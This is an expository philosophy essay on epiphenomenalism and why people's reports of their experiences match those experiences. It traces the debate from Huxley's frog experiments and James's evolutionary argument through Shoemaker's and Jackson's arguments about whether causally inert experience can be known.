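# Epiphenomenalism and the Match Between Experience and What We Say About It

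## Epiphenomenalism and why reports of experience trouble it

Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events in the brain cause conscious experiences, but experiences cause no physical events. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave its best-known defence in 1874. It has had few adherents, but philosophers keep returning to it because it follows from two beliefs that many people find reasonable separately: that experience is something more than physics and chemistry, and that physics and chemistry are enough to explain how a body moves. The view makes it hard to explain why people's reports of their own experiences are true. If a person with toothache says "my tooth hurts", epiphenomenalism implies that the ache played no part in causing those words, even though they are true.

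### From the tooth to the sentence

Physiologists can describe much of the process that leads from the tooth to a report of pain. Toothache usually begins in the pulp, the soft tissue inside the tooth. Edwards, Allison and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symptomatic irreversible pulpitis and other orofacial pain* that when the pulp becomes inflamed, chemicals such as histamine and bradykinin sensitise its nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage. The nociceptors then fire more easily, and sometimes with no stimulus at all. Their signals travel along the trigeminal nerve to a group of nuclei in the brainstem, where a second set of neurons carries them towards the thalamus and the cerebral cortex.

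Speech involves its own chain of events, which Kenyon, Boonstra and colleagues (2024) summarise in *The characteristics and reproducibility of motor speech functional neuroimaging in healthy controls*. Regions in the left temporal and frontal lobes, together with part of the right cerebellum, select and retrieve words. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, prepares the motor system. Several other regions then work with the strips of cortex that serve the lips, jaw and larynx. Muscles contract, air leaves the lungs, and a dentist hears the patient say "my tooth hurts".

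Neither paper covers how cortical activity that began with the tooth leads to one choice of words over another. Still, it is hard to see what could connect the activity to the words except more neurons, and epiphenomenalists and most of their opponents agree on this.

Edwards and colleagues distinguish nociception, the signalling of damage, from the pain that a person feels. The distinction matters in the clinic because a patient can have toothache in a healthy tooth when the fault lies higher up the nerve pathway. "My tooth hurts" is then a poor guide to the tooth's condition but a good description of the pain. A statement like this is a *report*, a piece of physical behaviour, spoken or written, that is about an experience.

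### Why some philosophers think experience is not physical

*Experience*, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to be in a state such as pain or seeing red. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, contrasts it with abilities such as telling stimuli apart, reporting information and controlling behaviour. A scientist can explain one of these abilities by finding a mechanism that performs it. But finding the mechanism seems to leave open why any experience accompanies its operation.

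*Physicalism* is the view that everything, including experience, is either physical or fixed by the physical facts. *Dualism* is the view that experiences are something over and above the physical. Few present-day dualists believe in souls. Most think the brain has both physical properties and experiential ones, which physics leaves out. They therefore need *psychophysical laws*, which determine which experience accompanies which physical state. Chalmers takes these to be basic laws of nature that, like the basic laws of physics, cannot be derived from anything deeper.

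Two thought experiments supply the usual grounds for dualism. In one, from *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. She can trace the causes from light striking the retina, through the nervous system, to the breath and vocal cords that produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours. It seems obvious that she learns something, and since she already had all the physical information, Jackson concluded that there must be information of another kind. He later gave up this conclusion, as he explains in *Postscript on Qualia*, but philosophers have continued to discuss the argument. Before her release, Mary already has a full explanation of why people *say* the sky is blue, and that explanation does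 not include what it is like to see blue.

The other thought experiment concerns *zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person, identical molecule for molecule. It winces and visits the dentist, but it has no experience, so there is nothing it is like to be one. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist. Chalmers's version of the argument needs only three premises: we can coherently conceive of zombies; if we can conceive of them, they are possible; and if they are possible, consciousness is not physical. "Possible" is meant very broadly here. Zombies may well break the actual laws of nature, and dualists expect them to, because on their view the psychophysical laws rule zombies out.

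Some physicalists deny that anyone who thought hard enough about a complete physical duplicate could still conceive of it as lacking experience. Others accept that we can conceive of zombies but deny that this shows they are possible. Robert Kirk, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, points out that in a loose enough sense we can conceive of pi being a rational number, which it cannot be. Another objection is that we also seem able to conceive of duplicates whom the physical facts alone make conscious. If being conceivable were enough to be possible, both these duplicates and zombies would be possible, but each possibility rules out the other.

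None of this has ended the dispute, and epiphenomenalism does not depend on either thought experiment. Anyone who is a dualist, for whatever reason, can accept it if they also hold a certain view about causes.

### Causal closure

That further belief is *causal closure*, the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Gabbani (2013) quotes this wording from the philosopher Barbara Montero, along with an older version from Jaegwon Kim, in which we never leave the physical domain however far back we trace a physical event's causes.

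In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, David Papineau (2005) explains that closure requires a physical cause that is sufficient, so that it needs no help from anything nonphysical, and immediate, so that it does not work through a nonphysical middle step. The principle covers only events that have a sufficient cause because some events in quantum mechanics are random. Even for these, Papineau argues, physical causes fix the probabilities, and a mind that influenced whether they happened would have to change those probabilities. He also stresses that closure does not imply that everything is physical, since a nonphysical realm could exist if it had no physical effects.

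On Papineau's account, conservation laws alone do not establish the causal closure of the physical world. Descartes held that nature conserves mass times speed, regardless of direction, so a mind could have changed the direction of particles in the brain without breaking his law. Leibniz's corrected laws of impact ruled this out. Newton's physics made mental influence possible again by allowing forces that act without contact, since nothing in principle prevented one of them from being mental. Most scientists were eventually persuaded by physiology, as detailed research on cells and nerves in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries found no sign of anything beyond ordinary physical forces. The case for closure is therefore inductive, and although it is strong for a case of that kind, it remains open to revision.

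Some philosophers contest causal closure. Chalmers notes that the standard formulation of quantum mechanics gives measurement a special role, which leaves room for consciousness to act. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) argues that closure cannot even be defined within the now dominant theory of causation, because that theory treats causes as things one could in principle manipulate, and the language of physics contains no corresponding asymmetry between cause and effect. If this is right, defenders of closure need another account of causation or another wording of their claim. The objection offers little support to a dualist who thinks an ache itself moves neurons, though, since the paper's own proposal adds no nonphysical force.

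When the patient in the dentist's chair says "my tooth hurts," the sound is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause. According to dualism, the ache is not physical, so it is not part of that cause. Papineau objects to treating the ache as a second sufficient cause. Effects do occasionally have two, as when a bullet and a bolt of lightning strike a man at the same moment, but he argues that such cases are rare accidents. Here there would be two causes every time a mental event had a physical effect, and no plausible mechanism would ensure that they always occurred together. A second cause would also not satisfy anyone who wants the ache to make a difference to what the patient says, since the patient would have said the same words without it.

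The remaining view is that the brain produces nonphysical experiences that have no effect on the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* describes this view as a theory of last resort, which people accept because every alternative seems worse to them. Most philosophers who foresee this conclusion give up one of the two beliefs instead.

### Two effects of one cause

The resulting picture is simple enough to draw. William Robinson, himself a defender of the view, gives this diagram in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999):

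```
M
↑
P1  →  P2  →  P3  →  ...
```

Let M be the patient's ache and P1 the cortical activity that accompanies it. P1 causes P2, the next brain event on the way to the speech areas, and later physical events continue the chain to the lips and larynx. According to epiphenomenalism, P1 also causes M, but M causes nothing.

To the person having the experience, this would look exactly like M causing P2. If nothing else causes M or P2, then P2 follows whenever M occurs, and if M had not occurred, P2 would not have either. Robinson compares this to a barometer. Storms regularly follow a fall in the barometer, and if it had not fallen there would have been no storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Something similar happens with pain, at least occasionally, when people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the burn. This shows that people can withdraw a hand without pain causing it,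 but not that pain never causes anything.

Jackson makes the same reply to people who find it obvious that the hurtfulness of pain is partly why a person says "It hurts". He answers that certain brain events cause both the hurtfulness and the saying. This is a good answer to the charge of obvious absurdity. But a report, unlike a storm, is about something and can be true or false.

So here is the difficulty. P1 and P2 produce the report. Why is it true of M?

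Jackson offers another comparison. You read in *The Times* that a football team has won, and you rightly conclude that *The Telegraph* will report the same, not because either paper copies the other but because both sent someone to the match. He uses this to show how, on his view, we can still infer other people's experiences from their behaviour, by reasoning back to the brain and from there to the experience. The comparison is a fair model of that inference, but it does less to explain why reports of experience are true. *The Times* is right about the match because the match led to the story, whereas the patient's report is about the experience, which is the other effect of the common cause. A closer comparison would be a column in *The Times* about what is in that morning's *Telegraph*, by a writer who has never seen a copy and gets it right every day.

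One can reply that the psychophysical laws guarantee the ache whenever P1 occurs. They do, but nothing in the physical chain depends on those laws. If they had paired P1 with a tickle, or with no experience at all, P2 and P3 would still have followed, and the patient would have said "my tooth hurts" and been wrong. The philosopher G. F. Stout made the general point in 1931, in a passage that Kirk quotes. He wrote that if epiphenomenalism is true, human bodies would have built their bridges, written their books and gone on arguing about materialism even if there had never been any experience.

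Experiments on the timing of the will do not resolve this. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet had volunteers press a button whenever they chose and note on a clock face when they first felt the urge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, electrical activity in their brains began to build up about 500 milliseconds before the press, while the urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Whatever this implies about whether urges start movements, it leaves open whether the felt urge caused the volunteers' reports of it. Robinson notes that such studies do not set out to test that question.

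### Knowledge, explanation and coincidence

Asking why the report is true of M runs together several questions, and an answer to one need not help with the others.

Can the patient know that they are in pain if the pain had no part in making them think or say so? Ordinarily, a belief seems to count as knowledge partly because what it is about helped to cause it. Someone knows there is juice in the fridge because they saw it, or heard from someone who did. Under epiphenomenalism, either the pain does not cause the patient's belief that they are in pain, or it does and, as Robinson points out, the belief can have no physical effects, because the pain would then have them too, through the belief. Jackson defended only the claim that the felt qualities of experience make no difference to the *physical* world. He allowed that they may affect other mental states, partly because it is otherwise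 hard to see how anyone could become aware of them. But on his view, awareness that arises in this way could not cause the patient to say they are in pain.

A separate question is what explains the reports. Even if we do know our experiences, we would still want to understand why people talk about the hurtfulness of pain or the way red looks, given that neurons cause this talk and a zombie's neurons would produce the same talk. If the complete explanation of why people call themselves conscious never mentions consciousness, it is unclear why anyone should take their saying so as evidence. Chalmers built a four-premise paradox around this worry in the 1990s. The problem is not limited to epiphenomenalism, since anyone who accepts the causal closure of the physical has to say where experience fits into the explanation of the reports.

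Epiphenomenalism also has trouble explaining why our reports match our experiences. Chalmers observes that on this view the match looks like "something of a lucky coincidence". There are possible worlds with the same physical history as ours but quite different psychophysical laws, in which people's reports have little to do with their experiences. He suggests that an epiphenomenalist might try to show that our laws are somehow the natural ones to expect, but adds that the burden of proof is on them. A person could be certain that reports and experiences agree without knowing why. Leibniz, who thought that mind and body never act on each other, explained their agreement by saying that God had arranged them in harmony from the start. A modern epiphenomenalist can appeal only to the psychophysical laws, which themselves need explaining.

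## 1874 to 1890: Huxley's automata and James's objection from pleasure and pain

Huxley came to epiphenomenalism through physiology, beginning with animals. Descartes had held that animals are machines without consciousness. In his Belfast lecture *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley (1874) agreed that animals are machines but thought it very unlikely that consciousness had appeared in humans with no simpler forms before it. He concluded that animals are machines that feel, and he then had to explain what the feeling does.

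### The frogs and the sergeant

Huxley started with a man who has severed his spinal cord in an accident. The man feels nothing in his feet and cannot move them at will, but his legs draw up if someone tickles his soles. Huxley inferred that the cord below the injury works without consciousness, and he assumed the same of a frog. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and dabs acetic acid on its flank below the cut, the frog rubs the acid off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter holds that leg, the frog eventually uses the other.

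Other frogs had lost only the front part of the brain, which Huxley took to be the organ of consciousness. Such a frog can live for months, perhaps years. It sits still unless something disturbs it, and it will starve rather than feed itself. But it swims when thrown into water, and if someone slowly turns over the hand it is sitting on, it climbs round the edge and settles on the other side. It seems blind, yet when an experimenter irritates its skin, it jumps and steers past a book standing between it and the light. The German physiologist Goltz had described these experiments, and Huxley repeated them with the same results.

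Huxley's human case came from a French physician, Dr Mesnet. A bullet had fractured the skull of a sergeant, F., at the battle of Bazeilles in 1870. Some months later he began having episodes of an abnormal state, which lasted fifteen to thirty hours and returned every two to four weeks. During them he walked, ate, smoked and dressed as usual, but he showed no sign of pain from pins or strong electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he wrote to his general, recommending himself for a medal. Mesnet kept pulling away the top sheet of paper, and each time F. carried on writing on the sheet below, until he had signed a page that was otherwise blank. He then read it over with moving lips and added corrections in the positions matching the words on the missing sheets.

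Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious, but he thought the frogs made it reasonable to suppose that F. was not. Since the frog swims and hops "quite as well without consciousness", he saw no evidence that consciousness, in an animal that has it, causes any of the brain changes that move its muscles. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does not help drive the engine. The comparison is slightly off, because a whistle does use up steam. Huxley saw no reason to exempt people, whom he called "conscious automata". He wrote that the feeling of deciding to act is a symbol of the brain state that causes the act.

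### What the experiments support

The experiments do not support this conclusion very well. Unlike a whole frog, the injured frog never starts anything by itself. The American psychologist and philosopher William James stressed this difference in *Are We Automata?* (1879). He pointed out that a physiologist can make a frog without its cerebral hemispheres croak, swim or stop on cue, but cannot predict what a frog with a whole brain will do. The operation removes a large mass of neurons and, on Huxley's assumption, the frog's consciousness too, so the experiments cannot show which loss made the difference. Even where the injured frog performs as well as a whole one, this proves only that the act *can* happen without consciousness, as when a hand leaves a hot stove before the burn hurts.

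Writers also disputed whether the frogs were unconscious. Klein argues in *Consciousness Is Motor* that experiments on decapitated frogs set off the whole controversy, and that one side took the animals' purposeful movements as evidence of consciousness in the spinal cord. G. H. Lewes, who took this view, began with the human brain, where feeling seems to guide action, and concluded that a dimmer feeling must guide the cord. Huxley began with the cord and reasoned up to the brain. James wrote that these two kinds of argument could "eat each other up to all eternity".

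Huxley's starting point raises a further difficulty that he did not discuss. Physicians know that the paralysed man feels nothing in his feet because he tells them so. Huxley conceded that the severed part of the cord might have a consciousness of its own that it could not report, and that no one could logically refute this claim. His evidence about where consciousness occurs therefore depends on people's reports being a good guide to their experience. But if his conclusion is right, experience has no part in causing these reports, so they face the same difficulty as the report of toothache.

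Without the frog experiments, the remaining support for Huxley's view is that physiology has generally succeeded in finding physical causes for movement, which is the argument for causal closure.

### James's argument from pleasure and pain

As a medical student in 1869, James began an essay in favour of the view, but gave it up when he saw that he had no proof. He returned to the subject in *Are We Automata?* and reworked that article for a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The view's modern name seems to come from that chapter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicians already used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it.

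James insisted that people should apply the theory to the hardest cases before accepting it. If we knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings completely, he wrote, we could explain every mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without supposing that Shakespeare had thoughts. We could explain everything anyone has ever said aloud in the same way. James thought the theory was conceivable despite this consequence, and he looked for facts that would count for or against it.

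Several of James's facts concern the usefulness of consciousness in general. A large brain responds to slight influences, which makes it adaptable but also erratic, and consciousness might bias it toward useful responses, as a weight biases a loaded die. We are most conscious when we hesitate, for instance before a dangerous leap, and least conscious when we act from habit. An epiphenomenalist can answer that extra brain activity produces the bias and that consciousness merely accompanies it. James conceded that better knowledge might show the brain to be reliable enough without help from consciousness.

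The argument that philosophers still discuss takes up about one paragraph. It goes like this:

1. What helps an animal to survive mostly feels good, and what harms it mostly feels bad. Hunger, suffocation, burns and exhaustion are unpleasant. Eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection explains this. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and, James says, live for four or five minutes.
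3. If feelings do not affect behaviour, natural selection cannot explain it. Burning might just as well have been a thrill and breathing an agony.
4. The pairing of good feelings with useful things is therefore evidence that feelings affect behaviour.

James knew there were exceptions. Many people enjoy drunkenness, which does them no good, but he thought the exceptions concerned experiences that were not vital or not universal. He also considered a reply based on breathing, which produces hardly any feeling when it is free and agony when it is blocked. On this reply, the agony might be only a sign that something has obstructed a nervous discharge. James answered that this would not cover hunger or sleepiness, which are not tied to any particular movement. He added that breathing may have become automatic through habits that feeling once guided. That suggestion depends on the inheritance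 of acquired habits, which most naturalists accepted in 1879 and biologists have since abandoned.

William Robinson defends epiphenomenalism but calls James's argument "formidable" in *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014), which sets it out in much the same steps. He treats it as a comparison between hypotheses. James claims only that the pairing would have no explanation if feelings did nothing, not that it would be impossible.

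### Sugar and a burn

Imagine two lineages of the same animal. In both, sugar on the tongue activates a circuit that keeps the animal eating, and a burn activates a circuit that makes it pull away. The lineages use slightly different neurons for these circuits, but the circuits are equally fast and reliable. In the *normal* lineage, the eating circuit produces delight and the withdrawal circuit produces pain. In the *swapped* lineage, the psychophysical laws attach the opposite feelings to the neurons involved, so sugar hurts and a burn feels delightful.

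If epiphenomenalism is true, these feelings have no effect on what the animals do. Both eat a ripe fig and go back for another, and both jerk a paw off a hot stone equally fast. Natural selection changes a population only when some variants leave more descendants than others. Since the two kinds of animal behave alike, they will leave equally many descendants apart from chance fluctuations, and the swapped animals will stay as common as the normal ones. If the swapped animals could talk, they would wrongly call the fig delicious and the stone agonising.

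If feelings have the effects common sense gives them, animals seek what feels good and avoid what hurts. An animal with pleasure and pain swapped would then spit out the fig and leave its paw on the hot stone. It would starve or die of its burns, and after some generations only normal animals would remain. This is how James explains why sugar tastes good to us.

An epiphenomenalist may object that the swapped lineage could never arise, because the laws of our world attach pleasant feelings to *every* circuit that makes an animal keep eating. If so, the match is explained by those laws rather than by natural selection. Evolution would have run exactly as it did if the laws had attached pain to every such circuit instead.

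### Klein on the pattern of feelings

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that most critics have answered a weaker argument than the one James gave. On his reading, James is concerned only with the pleasures and pains tied to survival, and relies on three facts about them: they fall into inborn patterns, these patterns correspond closely to what benefits or harms the body, and nearly everyone shares them, unlike the love of music or of drink. James regarded such features as signs of natural selection, and he was willing to call a trait a by-product when it lacked them. One example was the morbid fear of heights, which varies greatly from person to person and mostly harms an animal well built for climbing.

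Klein compares these signs with ones that biologists use today. The pecten is a complicated structure in front of the retina of a bird's eye, and biologists took its complexity as evidence that selection had shaped it long before they had a good idea of what it does. Precision is similar evidence, as in the Australian triggerplant, where a landing insect sets off a column of exactly the right length to dab it with pollen. Klein finds complexity and precision in human feelings too, with the help of the Victorian writer Grant Allen, whose catalogue of pains James admired. Practically everybody finds a gallstone worse than chapped lips and a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and the worse pains generally go with the greater threats to the body. The kind of feeling also suits the body's need, since dehydration brings an urge to drink and low blood sodium brings a craving for salt. Klein concludes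 that selection very probably shaped these feelings directly, which it could not have done if they had no effects.

This makes James's argument harder to dismiss, but it may prove less than Klein thinks. An epiphenomenalist can agree that selection produced the pattern and say that it did so by acting on brains. A broken limb is more dangerous than a lost hair, so animals whose brains reacted more strongly to it did better. If the laws attach stronger feelings to stronger reactions, one simple law explains the whole ranking of pains, with no need for further selection or many separate coincidences. The epiphenomenalist still has to explain why these feelings are painful rather than pleasant. Under different laws, a gallstone would have been intensely pleasant and chapped lips mildly pleasant, and the ranking would have been just as orderly.

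### By-products and the polar bear

The usual defence of epiphenomenalism is that feelings are by-products. Jackson illustrated this with the polar bear in the paper that introduced Mary. A polar bear's coat is heavy, which is a disadvantage because it slows the animal down. The coat evolved anyway because warm coats are heavy and the benefit of warmth outweighed the disadvantage. Jackson held that experiences likewise come with brain processes that help us to survive.

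This defence works well against a simpler argument that the philosopher Karl Popper gave in 1978. Popper reasoned that if Huxley were right, the mind would be useless and so could not have evolved. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), points out that Popper's argument needs the premise that useless features never evolve, which the polar bear's heavy coat shows to be false.

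James's argument has no such premise. He asks why we have *these* feelings on *these* occasions, and the by-product reply explains only why we have feelings at all. The bear's coat is a poor model for this pairing. Anyone who understands fur can work out that a coat thick enough to keep a bear warm will be heavy, but nobody can work out from the wiring of an eating circuit that it will produce delight instead of pain. For a dualist, that is a further fact, which psychophysical laws settle. Besides, the coat's weight affects the bear, so needlessly heavy fur would put it at a disadvantage, whereas feelings without effects could not put an animal at any disadvantage.

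A more recent version of the debate does not close this gap. Klein describes an argument by Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham that consciousness must be an adaptation because it does something complex, combining information from several senses into a single experience. Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini disagree in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015), where "spandrel" means a by-product. Klein reports their reply that some structure in the brain may do the combining. That is a reasonable answer to Nichols and Grantham, but James was writing about separate pains spread over a lifetime, and as Klein says, it is hard to see how the reply could extend to them.

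### Does "pleasure" just mean what the reward system produces?

William Robinson tries to explain the match itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the brain's sensory systems from its reward system. The sensory systems tell sugar from a burn, while he defines the reward system by its effects. An event belongs to the reward system if it helps make an animal continue or repeat whatever led to the event, or stop and avoid it. An animal can use fine discrimination to plan and quick evaluation to act, and to be successful it needs the two to agree. So selection explains why the taste of sugar comes to activate the part of the reward system that makes an animal continue.

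Robinson also proposes that in any possible world, "pleasure" refers to whatever effect those continuing and repeating events have in consciousness. It follows that useful things generally bring pleasure, and that this is not a coincidence.

On this proposal, the swapped animal is impossible as described. Its eating circuit makes it go back for figs, so whatever that circuit produces in its consciousness is pleasure. If pleasure is nothing more than this, Robinson has answered James. But in the example, the animal's experience also feels to it the way a burn feels to us. Robinson's definition allows that experience and only requires us to call it "pleasure". We can then restate James's question without that word by asking why the circuit that makes us go on eating produces the sort of feeling we have at dinner and not the sort we have when we touch a stove.

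The proposal also fits poorly with the usual reasons for being a dualist. Suppose someone told Mary, still in her black and white room, that "the experience of blue" refers to whatever a certain process in the visual system produces in consciousness. She would learn how to use the phrase but still not know what blue is like. Dualists usually insist on this difference between picking out an experience by its cause and knowing its character. Robinson's reply explains why sugar activates the reward system and burns do not, but it does not explain why activity in that system feels pleasant, which is what James's argument is about.

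### Whether the alternatives do better

James's argument favours the view that feelings have effects only if that view explains the match better than epiphenomenalism does. In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014), Joseph Corabi argues that it does not, and Robinson agrees with him on the main point. In an imaginary third lineage of animals, figs hurt and burns delight, as before, but pain *draws* animals towards its cause and delight drives them away. Their feelings cause their behaviour, and they eat the figs, avoid the hot stones and do as well as the normal animals. Given a law that pain makes animals withdraw, natural selection can explain why feelings fit behaviour, but it cannot explain why that law holds.

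Physicalists face a similar question. If pain is identical with some brain state, why is the state that makes us withdraw identical with pain and not with pleasure? They can reply that a true identity could not have been otherwise. Robinson answers that we can still understand how it might have turned out to be false, so their reply does not help us see why the match holds. Mørch draws a similar conclusion about the standard forms of physicalism and interactionism, since neither predicts which feeling goes with which behaviour. Their defenders can add the right pairings to their theories, but so can epiphenomenalists.

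She also considers how surprising the match is. Pain and pleasure might have been swapped, or one or both might have accompanied things that make no difference to survival. If each of these arrangements is about as likely as the actual one, the match is unlikely, but not extremely so. It is a much smaller coincidence than the apparent fine-tuning of physical constants for life, so there is less need to explain it. Even a very good explanation would not by itself make a view much more probable.

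Mørch thinks the best explanation is that pain makes creatures avoid things because of how it feels, and could not have had the opposite effect. The doubly swapped animals would then be impossible, and selection would remove the merely swapped ones, as James supposed. Many people who find James's argument convincing probably already assume something like this. They think the hurting itself makes an animal let go of a hot stone, and that a feeling that drew it back would not be pain. Since James, philosophers have extended the puzzle well beyond pleasure and pain, under the name of psychophysical harmony.

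## 1975 to 2021: Can we know experiences that cause nothing?

James objected that epiphenomenalists cannot explain why sugar tastes good and a burn hurts. Other critics go further and argue that nobody could know that a burn hurts if epiphenomenalism were true. Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, because an epiphenomenalist who accepted it would have to give up the evidence for epiphenomenalism. Robinson has been answering it since the early 1980s, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he calls it the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism, the view he defends.

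### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A person knows about a thing only if that thing helped to cause what they believe or say about it.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experiences do not help to cause anything that people believe or say.
3. So, if epiphenomenalism is true, nobody knows about their own experiences.
4. Nobody can know that epiphenomenalism is true without knowing about some experiences.
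5. So, if epiphenomenalism is true, nobody can know that it is.

Cases of perception make the first premise attractive. Nagasawa (2009), in *The Knowledge Argument and Epiphenomenalism*, retells one from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Kate believes there is a vase in front of her, but she is seeing a laser photograph of the vase, which stands between her and the real one. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the vase is there. A natural explanation is that the vase played no part in causing her belief. If epiphenomenalism is true, the patient with toothache seems no better placed than Kate.

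The fourth premise concerns the reasons for epiphenomenalism. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, points out that epiphenomenalists infer that brain events cause pain from the fact that pain regularly follows injury, and that they believe Mary learns something when she first sees colours. Someone who knows nothing about experiences cannot know that pain follows injury or that Mary learns anything. Epiphenomenalists would also lose their knowledge of other minds. Robinson argues that we can infer other people's pain because their bodies are like ours, and similar bodies probably hurt when similar things happen to them. That inference starts from knowledge of one's own pain.

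Epiphenomenalism could still be true, because brains might produce experiences that nobody ever knows about. But an epiphenomenalist who accepted the argument would have no reason to believe the theory and none to offer anyone else.

### Shoemaker on duplicates without feeling

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used a similar line of thought to reach a stronger conclusion. In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Shoemaker (1975) defended functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes wincing, worry and the wish for it to stop. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had objected that a state might have all of pain's causes and effects and still not feel like anything.

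Shoemaker replied that one of pain's effects is a belief about how one feels. A state with all the same effects would therefore produce wincing, the belief that something is wrong with one's body, and the belief that one has a pain of a certain unpleasant kind. Someone in that state would have all the evidence of being in pain that we have, both behavioural and introspective. If that person could feel nothing, then so could any of us, and no one could ever know about the feeling, even in their own case. Shoemaker thought it absurd that people who talk about how they feel are talking about something unknowable. He concluded that a duplicate whose states have the same causes and effects as ours, but who has no experience, is logically impossible.

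Shoemaker's argument covers zombies, since the states of a physical duplicate of a person would have all the same causes and effects, at least if beliefs about experience are physical states that a zombie could share. The argument concerns only the absence of experience, so it does not rule out swapped experiences. Shoemaker allowed that two people whose states have the same causes and effects might see colours differently, so that ripe tomatoes gave one of them the experience that grass gives the other.

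Shoemaker said he was assuming a causal theory of knowledge, on which a feature that makes no difference to what a state causes is "totally unknowable". He added that, on a causal theory of reference, we would not even be able to name such a feature, and the word "pain" could not refer to the way pain feels.

Even with this assumption, the step from "feelings are knowable" to "feelingless duplicates are impossible" is open to question. A clock that runs on a spring and one that runs on a battery can keep the same time, yet the spring still drives the first clock. Someone could likewise say that pain causes our belief that we are in pain, while something without feeling causes the same belief in the duplicate. Block published a rebuttal, and Shoemaker answered it in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. Epiphenomenalists cannot use the clock example, because they hold that feelings cause nothing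 in us either. Shoemaker's argument therefore threatens them more than it threatens other critics of functionalism, and they can resist it only by denying that knowledge needs a cause of this kind.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson published the story of Mary in a 1982 paper that also defended epiphenomenalism. He compared pain and the behaviour that follows it to a scene in a Western where one actor's fist crosses the screen and another's head jerks back. The first image seems to cause the second, but the projector produces both.

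Several philosophers noticed that the two parts of Jackson's paper fit together badly. According to the Mary argument, Mary gains knowledge when she sees red, but according to epiphenomenalism, the redness of her experience has no influence on what she does. Nagasawa traces this objection through Michael Watkins, Fredrik Stjernberg and Neil Campbell, who seem to have reached it independently. Jackson had written that Mary will not say "ho, hum" when she leaves the room. Campbell thought this persuades us because we assume the new colour causes her reaction. But if epiphenomenalism is true, Mary would react in the same way even if seeing a tomato produced no experience in her.

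In 1996 Jackson, writing with David Braddon-Mitchell, called this the most powerful reply he knew of to his argument. He described it as a "there must be a reply" reply, because it gives a reason to think the argument goes wrong but doesn't show where.

Two years later he announced that he had given up the argument. In his postscript, he reasoned that seeing red leaves a memory trace in the brain, which lets a person keep knowing what red is like when they are not looking at it. A trace with another origin would work just as well, so a person could in principle know what red is like without ever having seen it. Since physical events produced the trace, they fully explain how Mary came to know what red is like. Jackson then applied a rule of thumb that our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of how we came to hold them requires. The best theory of how Mary came to hold her new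 opinion involves only physical things, so she has no reason to think that she has learned about anything nonphysical.

Jackson also withdrew the comparison with newspapers. Readers can know that two papers report the same matches, but only because newspapers in general have affected those readers. He now thought that our right to rely on a common cause always depends, in the end, on something that has affected us.

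In an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, Jackson called his old defence of epiphenomenalism "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". He had always thought dualists should admit that their extra properties do not cause them to write articles about those properties, and he came to find this too hard to believe. For a while he was sure that the Mary argument failed but could not tell where it went wrong.

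Jackson settled on the explanation that a colour experience represents the world as being a certain way. In *Mind and Illusion*, he argues that people who reflect on seeing red think they have met a special property, when their experience only represents something as having one. Similarly, a story about a unicorn represents an animal with a horn, and we can understand the story even though the horn does not exist. Mary enters a new state when she sees a tomato, but on this account the state does not acquaint her with a property that physics leaves out.

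Not everyone accepted that Jackson had needed to change his mind. Robinson, in *Jackson's apostasy* (2002), objected that the argument in the postscript subtly begs the question. It may do so because the rule of thumb treats an opinion as reasonable only if the theory of its causes supports it, and epiphenomenalists deny that knowledge of experience works that way. The main question in what follows is whether they have good reason to deny this.

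### Weaker forms of epiphenomenalism

Some versions of epiphenomenalism avoid the second premise. Jackson's does, because it allowed experiences to affect other mental states. Mary's experience of red could therefore cause her knowledge of what red is like, provided that knowledge is not physical. Nagasawa points out that the critics overlooked this feature of Jackson's view.

In *Rejecting Epiphobia* (2021), Umut Baysan develops this kind of defence. "Epiphobia" was Fodor's word for philosophers' fear that their own theories might imply epiphenomenalism. Baysan is not an epiphenomenalist, but he thinks the fear is excessive because people confuse several different views with one another. One is that only some mental states have no effects, another is that mental states affect one another but nothing physical, and a third is that mental states have effects, but not because of their mental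 properties. Baysan combines these restrictions to get eight positions. He argues that only the strongest, on which no mental state causes anything in any way, faces a problem if knowledge requires a cause.

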